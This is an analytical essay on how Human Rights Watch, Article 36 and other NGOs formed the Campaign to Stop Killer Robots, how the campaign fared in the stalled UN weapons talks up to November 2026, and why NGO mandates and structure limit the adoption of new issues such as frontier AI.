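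A landmine cannot tell a soldier from a child, however well it is made, but better engineering might enable a robot to do so. If a weapon's legality depends on its quality, a technical standard seems a more natural remedy than a ban. The ICRC at first reasoned this way about landmines, when it favored mines that destroy themselves. A humanitarian organization that won a ban would also risk having kept a safer weapon off the battlefield.

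Defenders of blinding lasers could make a similar argument, since a blinded soldier is at least alive, but campaigners sought a ban anyway. The comparison is not exact, because a blinding laser injures people by design, while nobody could know in 2009 whether robots would kill more civilians than soldiers do. This uncertainty remained after the groups changed their position. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen cite an April 2016 interview, three years into the campaign, as evidence that influential people in disarmament still thought robotic weapons might reduce civilian harm. The argument may have slowed the groups' adoption of the issue, but they did not need to settle it before they acted.

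### Depleted uranium and armed drones

Unlike autonomous weapons, two other weapons had real or alleged victims and did not sound like science fiction. The network had known about depleted uranium for years. In 2001, the ICRC published comments on the munitions and the UN's environment agency studied their effects in Kosovo. A 2004 working paper already described the "emergence and decline" of the debate, and a 2008 article in *Disarmament Forum* discussed whether the weapons were the next target for disarmament.

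Even so, depleted uranium was no more prominent an issue in 2009 than autonomous weapons were, probably because its link to illness was disputed. The case suggests that the academics would have struggled even if they could have pointed to victims, unless they could also have shown that robots had caused the injuries.

Armed drones are a stranger comparison, because large organizations, including Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International, did work on them, and the public cared about the subject. For *Targeting Drones* (2021), Nylen interviewed 38 people and analyzed 300 advocacy documents to find out why more than a decade of activism had not produced a common message. Some groups, including Drone Wars UK and War on Want, wanted to ban drones, while others, including Amnesty, asked governments to use them lawfully.

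The groups still disagreed in January 2020, when an American drone killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in Baghdad. A media specialist who worked with several of them immediately tried to organize a joint statement. Some organizations wanted to call the strike illegal, but Human Rights Watch and Amnesty hesitated to use the word. More than a month later, the groups had nothing to publish. Nylen argues that weaker members of the network also shaped its message, because large groups could gain legitimacy by working with activists in countries such as Pakistan, and those activists could refuse.

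Nylen's evidence suggests that the academics' cause had an advantage all along, though most of that evidence concerns a later period and cannot show what campaigners were thinking in 2009. Armies were already using drones under human control, so groups could reasonably disagree about whether the aircraft or the orders were at fault. Fully autonomous weapons had no past strikes to argue over, and governments would not have had to give up a weapon they relied on. The subject's remoteness made it easy to dismiss, but it also made it easier for groups to agree on a complete ban once one of them was willing to propose it.

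## Human Rights Watch's decision to seek a ban, 2011–2013

In the autumn of 2011, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch, which had both dismissed autonomous weapons as science fiction, began to take them seriously. ICRC president Jakob Kellenberger raised them on 8 September in a speech to specialists in the laws of war at San Remo, Italy. In October they appeared in an internal planning memo at Human Rights Watch. Neither the speech nor the memo committed anyone to a campaign, and Human Rights Watch did not publicly call for a ban until thirteen months after the memo.

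### A speech and a memo

The text of the speech is in Kellenberger and Spoerri's *International Humanitarian Law and New Weapon Technologies* (2012). Kellenberger spoke first about cyberwarfare, then drones, and finally robots. He distinguished automated weapons from autonomous ones. An automated weapon runs by itself once soldiers have set it up, like a sentry gun that asks an intruder for a password and then fires or holds fire. An autonomous weapon would also learn or adapt as conditions changed, and no army yet had one.

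He said an automated weapon's ability to spare civilians would depend on its sensors and programming, but he was warier about autonomous weapons. He thought that programming them to obey the law might prove impossible, and that they raised legal, ethical and social questions that people should consider before developing them. He did not propose a ban or any other new rule, and he allowed that a robot might behave more cautiously than a soldier, but he insisted that the new technologies were not science fiction.

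Carpenter argues that the speech made autonomous weapons a legitimate concern for disarmament groups. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen reply that it was hardly a call to action and that Kellenberger seemed to prefer regulation. They cite his remark about sensors as evidence, but wrongly apply it to fully autonomous weapons. His comments on those weapons were closer to a warning. They are right, though, that he gave campaigners nothing to rally behind. Philip Spoerri, the ICRC's director for international law, closed the meeting by saying that the lawfulness of most weapons depends on how people use them. He also thought someone would remain responsible for a robot's actions, because someone would have switched it on.

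The ICRC later said it had first publicly expressed concern about the weapons in 2011, but it did not join the campaign that followed. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *ICRC on new technologies and warfare*, the ICRC sent an observer to the campaign's first conference in April 2013 and was still considering its position. That September it asked states to assess the harm the weapons might do to people. So only one of the two hubs in Carpenter's theory helped to start the campaign.

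Human Rights Watch was in no hurry. Mary Wareham, who later coordinated the campaign for the organization, told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen in 2017 that people passed the October memo around for about a year "with no particular urgency". The memo came only a few weeks after the speech, but none of the remarks they quote connects the two.

### Article 36 calls for a ban

Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash, the former campaigners against cluster munitions, had started a group called Article 36 in 2011. Nash told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that he and Moyes could not find an existing organization that would let them work on whichever weapons needed attention. They named the group after a provision in a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful.

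On 5 March 2012 Article 36 called for a ban on autonomous weapons. It was the first NGO to do so, according to its own *Killer robots debate gets serious*, and Carpenter said the same that May. She later gave the month as April, but the group's own date is probably more accurate. In *Ban autonomous armed robots*, Bolton, Nash and Moyes compared autonomous weapons to landmines. They argued that a weapon triggered by a person coming near it can rarely distinguish a soldier from a civilian, and that most states had already rejected one weapon of that kind. The comparison linked an unfamiliar technology to a treaty that the disarmament groups had helped to win.

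Article 36 was tiny and barely a year old, but it was well connected. Carpenter met Moyes and Nash in New York in May 2012, while they were lobbying governments about explosive weapons on behalf of a network that included Human Rights Watch. She noted that Article 36's staff had personal ties to Human Rights Watch's arms division, the ICRC and two UN offices. She thought the group was setting itself up as the hub that the isolated single-weapon networks lacked. It also had links to the academics who had first raised the issue. In an April 2013 paper on British policy, Article 36 stated that its staff belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control.

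Human Rights Watch began researching the weapons soon after Article 36's call, according to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen. Its staff also began sounding out groups they had worked with on cluster munitions.

### The founding meeting and the steering committee

Representatives of seven organizations met in New York on 19 October 2012 and agreed to form the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen date the meeting to 17 November, but the campaign's records, which are older, give an October date. That date appears in the campaign's *Our campaign and call to action* (2013) and in Mines Action Canada's press release for the public launch, *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*. In October 2015 the campaign (2015) told a UN committee that the meeting had taken place three years earlier, in the same month.

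The two accounts also disagree about who was there. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen include Facing Finance, Peace Movement Aotearoa and a Latin American network. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Our first year of campaigning* (2013) instead lists the robot arms committee, the Nobel Women's Initiative and the Pugwash Conferences, an organization of scientists. The campaign's list is more credible, because a release on the news site Scoop describes Peace Movement Aotearoa as the campaign's coordinator in New Zealand at the launch, not one of the organizations that led it. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen may have used a list of the steering committee from a later year.

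Changes in membership also explain why sources give different sizes for the steering committee.

| Date | Members | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| October 2012 | 7 | Article 36, Human Rights Watch, IKV Pax Christi, International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Mines Action Canada, Nobel Women's Initiative, Pugwash Conferences |
| April 2013 | 9 | The same seven, with Association for Aid and Relief Japan and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom |
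| October 2018 | 11 | Six international NGOs, a regional network and four national NGOs |
| After 2021 | 10 | Three international NGOs, a regional network and six national NGOs |

The correct number of groups for the launch is nine. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen count eight because they omit the Japanese group. The figure of eleven comes from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee members* (2018), and ten comes from Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee*, a later page under the campaign's shorter name.

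Carpenter wrote in World Politics Review that nine organizations joined the steering committee within a month of Human Rights Watch's report, which came out on 19 November. But seven of the nine had already joined in October, so the published report cannot have persuaded them. They may have known that it was being written, and Human Rights Watch's private decision to lead may have influenced them more than anything it published.

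The academics' presence among the seven also matters. Wareham recalled that the groups settled the campaign's goal at the founding meeting, and by the campaign's account the robot arms committee was there. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen write that Human Rights Watch first approached its old partners and only "eventually" invited Noel Sharkey, which may be true of the informal talks.

### *Losing Humanity*

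Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots* with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Steven Goose, the director of its arms division, edited the report, and Jody Williams commented on it at length. *Losing Humanity* sorts weapons by the role of the human operator. A weapon with a human "in the loop" attacks only on a person's command. A weapon with a human "on the loop" can attack unaided while a person watches and can intervene. Nobody can intervene when the human is "out of the loop", and Human Rights Watch directed its demand for a ban mainly at this category. Carpenter, writing on Duck of Minerva the day the report appeared, thought the distinction useful because earlier critics had often confused autonomous weapons with drones.

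Human Rights Watch based its legal argument on two rules that bind every army. Soldiers may not target civilians, under the rule of distinction, and they may not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, under the rule of proportionality. Human Rights Watch argued that both rules require judgments a machine cannot make. To tell a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter, for example, a soldier has to understand what the person intends. Proportionality is even harder to judge, because the value of a target changes during a battle. An ammunition truck near a school might be worth the risk on the morning of a decisive attack but not the next day.

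Human Rights Watch also invoked the Martens Clause, the appeal to public conscience that critics of blinding lasers had used. It further argued that it could be hard to hold anyone accountable if a robot killed civilians unlawfully, because a court might be unable to convict a commander who had not chosen the target and could not meaningfully punish the robot.

In a comment under Carpenter's post, a reader named Mark objected that the law forbids excessive harm to civilians but does not require armies to keep civilian deaths to a minimum, so a commander could lawfully use an autonomous weapon where the added risk was small. He also thought Human Rights Watch had simply asserted that machines would never understand intentions. If the case for a ban depended on what software could not do, he expected governments to respond with codes of ethics and cautious deployment. He preferred to argue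 that people have a right not to die by a machine's decision, however accurate the machine is.

Carpenter replied that Human Rights Watch's mandate required it to argue from human rights and humanitarian law, and that its staff were used to thinking about protecting civilians. Campaigners also choose the argument most likely to persuade their audience, which in this case included military lawyers.

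Human Rights Watch itself soon put more emphasis on the moral argument. At an NGO conference that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots held in London on 22 April 2013, Goose told participants that this argument would prevail, according to the campaign's report. He relied on what he called the "ugh" factor, the revulsion people feel when they learn that no human would decide whom to kill. Better sensors would not answer that objection, so it avoids the main weakness of the legal case.

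About 65 campaigners from 30 NGOs attended. The campaign launched publicly the next day, and a friendly robot handed out stickers near Parliament. The campaign then had 22 member organizations in ten countries, according to the release on Scoop. By November it had 48 in 23 countries.

### Why they asked for a ban

Wareham distinguished Human Rights Watch's work, which she called humanitarian disarmament, from the older practice of limiting weapons by agreement. "We don't do arms control," she told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen. "Arms control is about controlling weapons."

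In arms control, governments that own a weapon usually bargain over how many each may keep or where they may put them, to make war between them less likely. Advocacy groups can advise, but those governments decide. Humanitarian disarmament groups ask every state to give up the weapon altogether. They can go ahead without the strongest armies and rely on stigma to restrain states that don't join. Carpenter, on Duck of Minerva in 2015, repeated an activist's summary of the method, which she had found in an article by the political scientist Denise Garcia: "They may not join the treaty, but the treaty will join them."

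Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen argue that skills also shaped this preference. A ban on humanitarian grounds let the experienced campaigners use what they had learned from the landmine and cluster munition campaigns, whereas regulation would have favored the academics' technical knowledge.

They probably overstate the contrast between the academics and the professionals. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), Sharkey called for the prohibition of lethal targeting by autonomous robots. Carpenter wrote on Duck of Minerva that Sharkey's committee, at a 2010 meeting in Berlin, had proposed a norm against deploying such weapons. If so, the academics had moved toward prohibition before any established NGO took up the issue, and Human Rights Watch did not have to impose the goal on them.

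Campaigners gave their own reasons for a ban. In Human Rights Watch (2013), a press release for the launch, Goose called for one before "investments, technological momentum, and new military doctrine make it impossible to stop". At the conference he cited the treaty on blinding lasers as a precedent. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch reported that participants in a workshop discussed why a treaty was needed if existing law already ruled the weapons out. They answered that a special treaty would carry more stigma, would be easier to enforce, and could cover development and production, whereas the laws of war mainly govern use.

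The workshop took a precautionary approach to the possibility that robots would improve until they protected civilians better than soldiers did. Campaigners did not want to wait to find out whether this would happen, because by then armies would own the weapons.

Campaigners seeking a ban still faced a technical debate. Moyes reported from another workshop that everyone agreed on the principle of human control over attacks but found it much harder to say where control ended. Some ships already carried highly autonomous systems that shot down incoming missiles, and the participants found these acceptable. A person who only pressed a button when a red light came on would add very little. The lawyers thought it too early to define the weapons and noted that negotiators usually agree on definitions last. The campaign could therefore start with a simple demand and argue about the boundary later.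 A campaign for regulation could not have done this, because the boundary would have been its whole subject.

### Gatekeepers or competitors

Carpenter thought the report confirmed her theory that well-connected organizations decide which causes spread. On Duck of Minerva she called its publication "a watershed moment" because Human Rights Watch could make a fringe concern respectable, and because a long report, unlike a press release or an agenda item, showed that the organization meant to spend staff time and money on the issue. She expected Human Rights Watch to lead a coalition that would include its former partners from the landmine and cluster munitions campaigns. The coalition already existed but had not yet gone public.

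The growth in membership supports her. The robot arms committee had been warning people for years, and Article 36 had called for a ban seven months earlier, but neither she nor Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen name an organization that joined that call before Human Rights Watch began to organize. Within about a year of the New York meeting, the campaign had grown from seven members to 48.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen give the opposite account. They argue that Human Rights Watch was content to wait until a smaller group acted, then moved quickly to gain control of the issue, because those who join a coalition later find it hard to change its terms.

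Their evidence comes from six campaigns, on landmines, cluster munitions, small arms, nuclear weapons, explosive weapons and killer robots. They mapped the links between the official partners' websites, interviewed people at the best-connected groups, and reconstructed campaigners' careers from LinkedIn and Facebook profiles, campaign documents and earlier studies.

They found that the same people had led one campaign after another. Wareham had helped Williams coordinate the landmine campaign in the 1990s, worked on cluster munitions and small arms at Oxfam New Zealand, and then returned to Human Rights Watch. Nash had been an assistant to New Zealand's disarmament ambassador before he coordinated the coalition against cluster munitions. Laura Boillot managed and later directed that coalition, then joined Article 36. Other campaigners said they had joined the killer robots campaign because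 they knew these people. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen count eight steering committee members, seven of which had been closely involved in the landmine campaign or had leaders who had been. Several had never worked on autonomous weapons.

This is good evidence about who joins campaigns but weaker evidence about why they join. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen attribute much of the pattern to career interests, but someone who has spent twenty years trying to ban weapons may believe in the cause, and their career history would look the same. The sample also leaves out any issue that the same professionals considered and dropped.

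The link counts also don't measure how much an organization does for a campaign. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom had the highest centrality score in the killer robots campaign but was doing little for the campaign. On the League's disarmament website in June 2017, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen found 28 mentions of "killer robots" and 228 of "nuclear ban negotiations". Boillot likewise named explosive and nuclear weapons as Article 36's priorities that month. An organization can lend a campaign its name and have a staff member on the steering committee without contributing much else.

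Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen's account of timing is also weaker than their account of membership. They argue that campaigns begin when an earlier one frees people for new work, but in 2012 the same circle was still busy with explosive and nuclear weapons. Boillot complained that running three campaigns at once had left all of them short of money and attention. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen call this a "pathology" that arises when groups start early to gain control. But if campaigns can begin either because staff are free or because rivals are moving, the theory can explain a launch at almost any time.

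### The ten groups again

In the earlier example, an entrepreneur who pitched to both hubs had about a 23 percent chance of starting a campaign. Suppose instead that the hubs join only after three small groups have. If each of the eight small groups has a 25 percent chance of accepting, the chance that at least three accept is about 32 percent. The entrepreneur should therefore begin with the small groups, as long as each is more than about 21 percent likely to accept.

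Under this rule the entrepreneur no longer needs to persuade a hub directly. But hubs still matter, because the last five groups join only after the hubs do.

The killer robots case suggests a change to the example. The robot arms committee was a small NGO, and for about three years it put no visible pressure on Human Rights Watch. Its founders could not have run an international campaign alone, so a large organization lost nothing by waiting. Moyes and Nash could have run one. Suppose only two of the eight small groups have people like them, and either group can draw in the hubs by joining. With the same one-in-four odds, the entrepreneur's chance is then about 44 percent, and pitching to the other six groups would not improve it.

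### What would decide between them

The second account more easily explains Article 36's early call and a steering committee full of landmine campaign veterans. Carpenter's theory explains both better than it may seem to, because she holds that influence comes more from ties than from size, and by that standard Article 36 was never peripheral. The competitive account has trouble explaining the ICRC's absence, because an organization that feared losing its say over a new weapons treaty would have had strong reason to join early.

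The dates are also a problem for Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen's account. Human Rights Watch had autonomous weapons on its planning memo in October 2011, five months before Article 36's call in March 2012, so Article 36 did not give it the idea. The call may have hurried Human Rights Watch along, but Wareham said that the lack of urgency lasted about a year, which would be until about October 2012. Either she was speaking loosely or the call did not alarm her colleagues much.

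Another explanation is that the subject was probably becoming more urgent to specialists for reasons unrelated to the NGOs, although Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen are right that no public event set off the campaign. Two days after *Losing Humanity* came out, the US Department of Defense issued its first public policy on autonomy in weapons. Goose told the London conference that the department had accepted many of Human Rights Watch's concerns and would not acquire fully autonomous weapons for some years, although senior officials could override the policy. The department could hardly have written it in two days, so it must have been working on the question at the same time as Human Rights Watch.

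The other campaigns in their study give mixed evidence. A doctors' organization proposed the campaign against nuclear weapons in 2006, and it began the next year without either of Carpenter's hubs in charge. It won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017, so a campaign can succeed without a hub leading it. Moyes and Nash led the network on explosive weapons, with Human Rights Watch as one member of its steering committee. In 2019, after eight years, that network had about 40 member NGOs, fewer than the killer robots campaign gathered in the seven months after its launch. This comparison supports Carpenter's argument, but only slightly, because a complete ban is easier to sign up to than limits on where armies may use ordinary bombs.

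On present evidence, Human Rights Watch's decision best explains why the campaign grew so fast, and Article 36 may have affected the timing of that decision. The competitive account now lacks direct support, but internal records from between March and October 2012 could provide it if they show staff saying they started work on the report because Article 36 had gone public. Asking the other founders whether they would have joined a campaign that Article 36 led alone would also help.

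## Results of the killer robots campaign, 2013–2026

The campaign had 48 member organizations by November 2013, a year after Human Rights Watch and six other groups founded it. Thirteen years later it had more than 300, according to Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, but it had not won a treaty. The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions had each won a treaty about five years after their coalitions formed, and the campaign against nuclear weapons had won one in ten years.

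### A place on the UN's agenda

Governments took up the subject quickly. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) dates the first UN talks to 2014, the year after the campaign's public launch. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty states had used to ban blinding lasers. In 2016, at the treaty's five-yearly review conference, its members set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

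The timing suggests that the campaign helped start the talks. Some governments might have raised the subject anyway, since the US Department of Defense was already writing its own policy in 2012, but they would have had less reason to hurry.

The ICRC, the hub that had held back in 2013, also came to back the campaign's demand. In 2022, Human Rights Watch listed it among those who thought a new treaty was necessary. Before the 2026 review conference, the ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* urged states to negotiate a protocol, an addition to the CCW that would cover only these weapons.

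It is harder to say how many governments the campaign won over, because the published figures count support for different things.

| Date | States | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | More than 100 | A legally binding instrument, in a statement by the Non-Aligned Movement |
| 2022 | More than 70 | A new treaty with prohibitions and restrictions |
| 2024 | 161 | A General Assembly resolution urging the experts to finish their work soon |
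| September 2025 | 42 | Negotiations based on the experts' draft |
| Autumn 2025 | 156 | A General Assembly resolution "with a view to future negotiation" |
| November 2026 | About 100 | Binding rules within a short time |

The 2021 figure includes a whole bloc for which one delegate spoke, and some of its members may have cared little about the subject. Without them, support grew from about 70 states to about 100 in four years, but with them it may hardly have grown.

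Stop Killer Robots reported 161 votes in favour in 2024, and Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported 156 the following year. The 2025 figure probably comes from the assembly's disarmament committee, which votes on drafts before the full assembly does, so the fall means little. No single state can block a General Assembly resolution, but these resolutions are not binding, and a government that wanted only a voluntary code could vote for this one. The 42 states that said they were ready to negotiate are a better measure of firm support in 2025. According to Stop Killer Robots, supporters of a paper that Brazil submitted that November included states with a declared military interest in the weapons, so the demand did not come only from countries that had nothing to give up.

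### How one state can stop the talks

The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, which a 2005 UN legal opinion defined as "the absence of objection rather than a particular majority." A single government that is content with existing law can therefore block negotiations that the other 127 parties want, without having to persuade anyone or offer an alternative.

States can use the rule to block procedure as well as substance. In March 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russian delegates could not travel to Geneva, ostensibly because of sanctions, and Russia refused to adopt the experts' agenda. The experts lost two of their five days and spent the other three in informal sessions with no procedural standing. In July, Russia disputed how the group's report should describe the March meeting. Most states wanted the experts to meet for 20 days in 2023, but Russia and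 a few others objected. In November 2023, states renewed the group's mandate and allowed it ten days of meetings a year until the 2026 review conference, according to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023).

The experts applied the same principle to their own draft. By December 2025 they had provisionally agreed to describe an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. But GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' working draft, states that nothing has reached consensus "until everything has reached consensus." A state could therefore accept the definition and later undo it by objecting to an unrelated clause.

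Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2025) noted that it seemed to have been difficult to find a delegation willing to chair the 2026 review conference.

### Human Rights Watch proposes another forum

The review conference of December 2021 failed to open negotiations. Most parties wanted a binding instrument, but Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed one. The conference told the experts only to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures." The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accused a minority of states, including Russia and the United States, of using the consensus rule to hold the majority hostage.

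In November 2022 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's clinic advised governments to negotiate somewhere else. They pointed out that states had agreed on three disarmament treaties after becoming frustrated with forums that required consensus. Governments negotiated the landmine treaty of 1997 and the cluster munitions treaty of 2008 at conferences outside the UN, and the General Assembly started the talks that produced the nuclear ban of 2017.

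All three processes brought together states that already wanted a treaty. They set deadlines, allowed NGOs and survivors to take part, and could settle disagreements by vote. A government that disliked the text could stay out but could not stop other states from adopting it.

The drawback is that a treaty binds only the states that join it. No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban, and Russia and the United States would presumably stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons that other states had written over their objections. A CCW protocol would have their consent, although they would not have to ratify it. Stigma is less likely to restrain these two countries when they are racing to develop a weapon than when they could replace it.

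Human Rights Watch addressed its advice to governments because an NGO cannot convene a treaty conference. A state had to offer to host the talks, and others had to attend. Four years later, Human Rights Watch was still working through the CCW, as were the main supporters of a treaty. On 12 November 2026 it joined Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots in asking the CCW's next review conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had told states that they had a procedural option if they could not reach consensus.

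### The review conference of November 2026

The campaigners were more hopeful because the experts had finally finished a text. In early September the group adopted its report by consensus, including a set of "elements of an instrument", "without prejudging its nature", according to a United Nations transcript. States could agree to the elements partly because they had not settled what the elements were for. Human Rights Watch (2026) and its partners saw them as the basis for a treaty, while Turkey called them a solid basis for work under whatever mandate the review conference might choose, according to another United Nations transcript.

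Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states start negotiating a set of rules. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). The United States wanted any negotiations to last up to five years, and France tried to interest both sides in a mix of binding and voluntary measures, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

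When the conference opened on Monday 16 November, Russia objected to the participation of observers, including the European Union and NGOs. Delegates did much of the week's work informally behind closed doors. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the changes to the mandate. Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, so his verdicts are partisan, but news reports agree with him about the result.

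| Time | Proposed mandate |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
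| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Delegates had heard that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The majority dropped one phrase after another to keep Russia and the United States in the agreement, and the talks ended after four in the morning. States now have until 2028 to work on an instrument that may or may not be binding.

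How many governments actually opposed negotiations is unclear. One diplomat told the news agency AFP that only a single delegation was actively against them. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia. Under the consensus rule, a state that wants the talks to fail can keep quiet as long as another state objects, so Russia's isolation at the talks is weak evidence that the United States or Israel would have accepted a treaty.

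Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass "half full or half empty", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Human Rights Watch called it "disappointing", according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The talks have moved forward somewhat since 2021, when the experts had to work on "possible measures". In 2023 their task became "elements of an instrument", and states are now to work on an instrument itself. At that rate a treaty is still a long way off, although António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

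### Influence without a veto

Support from large organizations gave the campaign access to the talks and the knowledge to use that access. In July 2022, when Russia and India tried to stop an NGO from commenting on the experts' draft report, Austria, Canada, Mexico and many other states defended it, and the chair let the NGO continue. The United States also defended the NGO, though it still opposed the treaty the campaigners wanted.

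A standing coalition also matters when talks last this long, because a lone academic would have struggled to send people to Geneva year after year. The next round will take two more years. This result fits Carpenter's theory, which explains which causes get a campaign but not whether the campaign will win.

The coalition's size, 300 member organizations, did not help with Russia. Groups that rely on public opinion can embarrass a government that cares about its reputation among their supporters, but in 2022 Russia accepted widespread condemnation at the talks without changing course.

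### Did the campaign choose the wrong model?

The campaign took much of its strategy from the fight against landmines, but the strategy suited landmines better because an army can count mines, hand them over and destroy them. A drone that strikes under a pilot's control may choose its own targets after a software change. An inspector who examined the drone might not be able to tell whether it could do this, so a state could join a ban and secretly evade it.

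The ban on blinding lasers is the better precedent, but it covered one narrow type of weapon, which major powers could give up without fear of losing a war. Autonomy could improve many weapons, and the United States and Russia do not want to rule it out.

The campaign argued early on that machines could not obey the laws of war, a legal argument that opponents could easily answer. At the July 2022 talks in Geneva, Russia, India and the United States argued that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties, and Russia added that machines do not panic. Cuba replied that human panic might be a good thing. The delegates could not settle the question because the answer depends on weapons that engineers are still improving.

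Campaigners have changed their demand in ways that answer part of this criticism. By 2022 Human Rights Watch wanted states to prohibit systems that inherently lack meaningful human control, prohibit systems that target people, and regulate the rest. The first prohibition and the rules for other systems depend on what the human operator does, so they apply to any hardware. The ban on targeting people applies however accurate the machine is. Verification remains a problem, as it would for almost any rule about software.

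Human Rights Watch blames the forum for the lack of a treaty, and the events of November 2026 largely support that view. Most of the parties had come to support the demand, but the consensus rule let the others block it. The group's argument that an outside process would do better rests on three cases in which such a process produced a treaty. Because all three succeeded, they don't show how often the approach would fail with other weapons. None of the three weapons was a new technology that major armies were still learning to use.

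The other main criticisms concern timing and money. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen blame early launches for the shortages that Laura Boillot of Article 36 complained about. Her complaint is one participant's judgment, and the killer robots campaign still grew its membership about sixfold after 2013, though many of those members may have contributed little besides their names.

More money could hardly have won Russia's agreement, but it might have paid for more lobbying in the capitals of friendly governments, where ministers would have to approve a conference outside the CCW. Thin funding may therefore have hurt the campaign most in its efforts to secure such a conference, which was a realistic alternative to agreement within the CCW.

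Campaigners defend their early start by saying that waiting would have been worse. By 2026 the weapons had reportedly been used in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. These reports support the warning Steven Goose of Human Rights Watch gave at the campaign's launch, but they also mean the early start did not secure a ban while the weapons were still hypothetical. A later campaign would have been able to point to victims, but it would also have had to persuade even more powerful users.

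The choice of forum is open again. Nakamitsu wanted governments to start work under the new mandate as early as the Monday after the conference. Løvold thinks states serious about a treaty must now look outside the CCW, and some former military officials also want governments to consider doing so. A conference outside the CCW would need at least one state to host it, and the seven that proposed negotiations in November are the obvious candidates.

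## How mandates, internal structure and donors limit new issues

When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause on frontier AI in March 2023, Human Rights Watch had been campaigning against killer robots for about ten years. It spent $7.3 million more than it took in during the year to June 2023, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Human Rights Watch Inc*. An employee who wanted it to support the pause would have had to convince colleagues that the issue fell within its mandate, then find staff and money for the work. Practitioners in Carpenter's focus groups mentioned such obstacles but relied on them less consistently when judging particular causes. Within a single organization, though, these obstacles can end a proposal before anyone asks what other groups think.

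### Missions that seldom widen

A mission statement tells donors and staff what kind of work they are supporting. In *Crowded Out* (2025), Bush and Hadden compare two conservation groups. The WWF's mission covers the natural environment of the whole planet, so it can start work on another species at any time. Pandas International exists to preserve the giant panda, so work on another species would contradict its stated purpose.

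The two political scientists coded the breadth of the missions of a sample of American international NGOs, both at founding and at the time of the study. Ninety-six percent had kept the same breadth, 3 percent had gone from specialist to generalist, and 1 percent had narrowed. Data were missing for a tenth of the sample. The sample covered conservation, democracy promotion, global health and humanitarian aid, so the figures provide little direct evidence about consumer groups or most human rights groups.

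The categories are also coarse. Bush and Hadden class Amnesty International as a generalist because it works worldwide and on many topics within human rights. It could take up or drop many subjects without changing category. Advocates have pressed it to do more on development and climate change. A large generalist that took up frontier AI would probably call it a new program and keep the same mission statement.

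For such a group, the mandate is mostly a matter of interpretation. Much of Human Rights Watch's work documents harm that has already happened, such as the Syrian government's use of chemical weapons. Killer robots had harmed nobody, but the arms division argued that they fell within the mandate because they could not obey the laws of war. No equally old body of law governs the training of AI models. A staff member who proposed limits on frontier AI would have to say which human right a company violates by building a model that has not yet hurt anyone, and a skeptical colleague could answer that the organization should wait until one has.

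Staff also have their own reasons to resist new issues. Bush and Hadden cite a survey of NGO leaders in which avoiding "mission creep" was among the most common descriptions of an effective organization. People who joined or donated for one purpose may leave if the group seems to have adopted another.

### Who has to agree

In *Internal Affairs*, the political scientist Wong studied seven organizations, including Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and the ICRC, to find out why some have more influence on human rights norms than others. Quarter's *Book Review* explains that she divides agenda-setting into three parts: who may propose an issue, who can enforce the choice, and who carries it out. She found that the most successful groups centralize proposal and enforcement but spread the work of carrying out decisions widely. In her view, this structure matters more than an organization's wealth.

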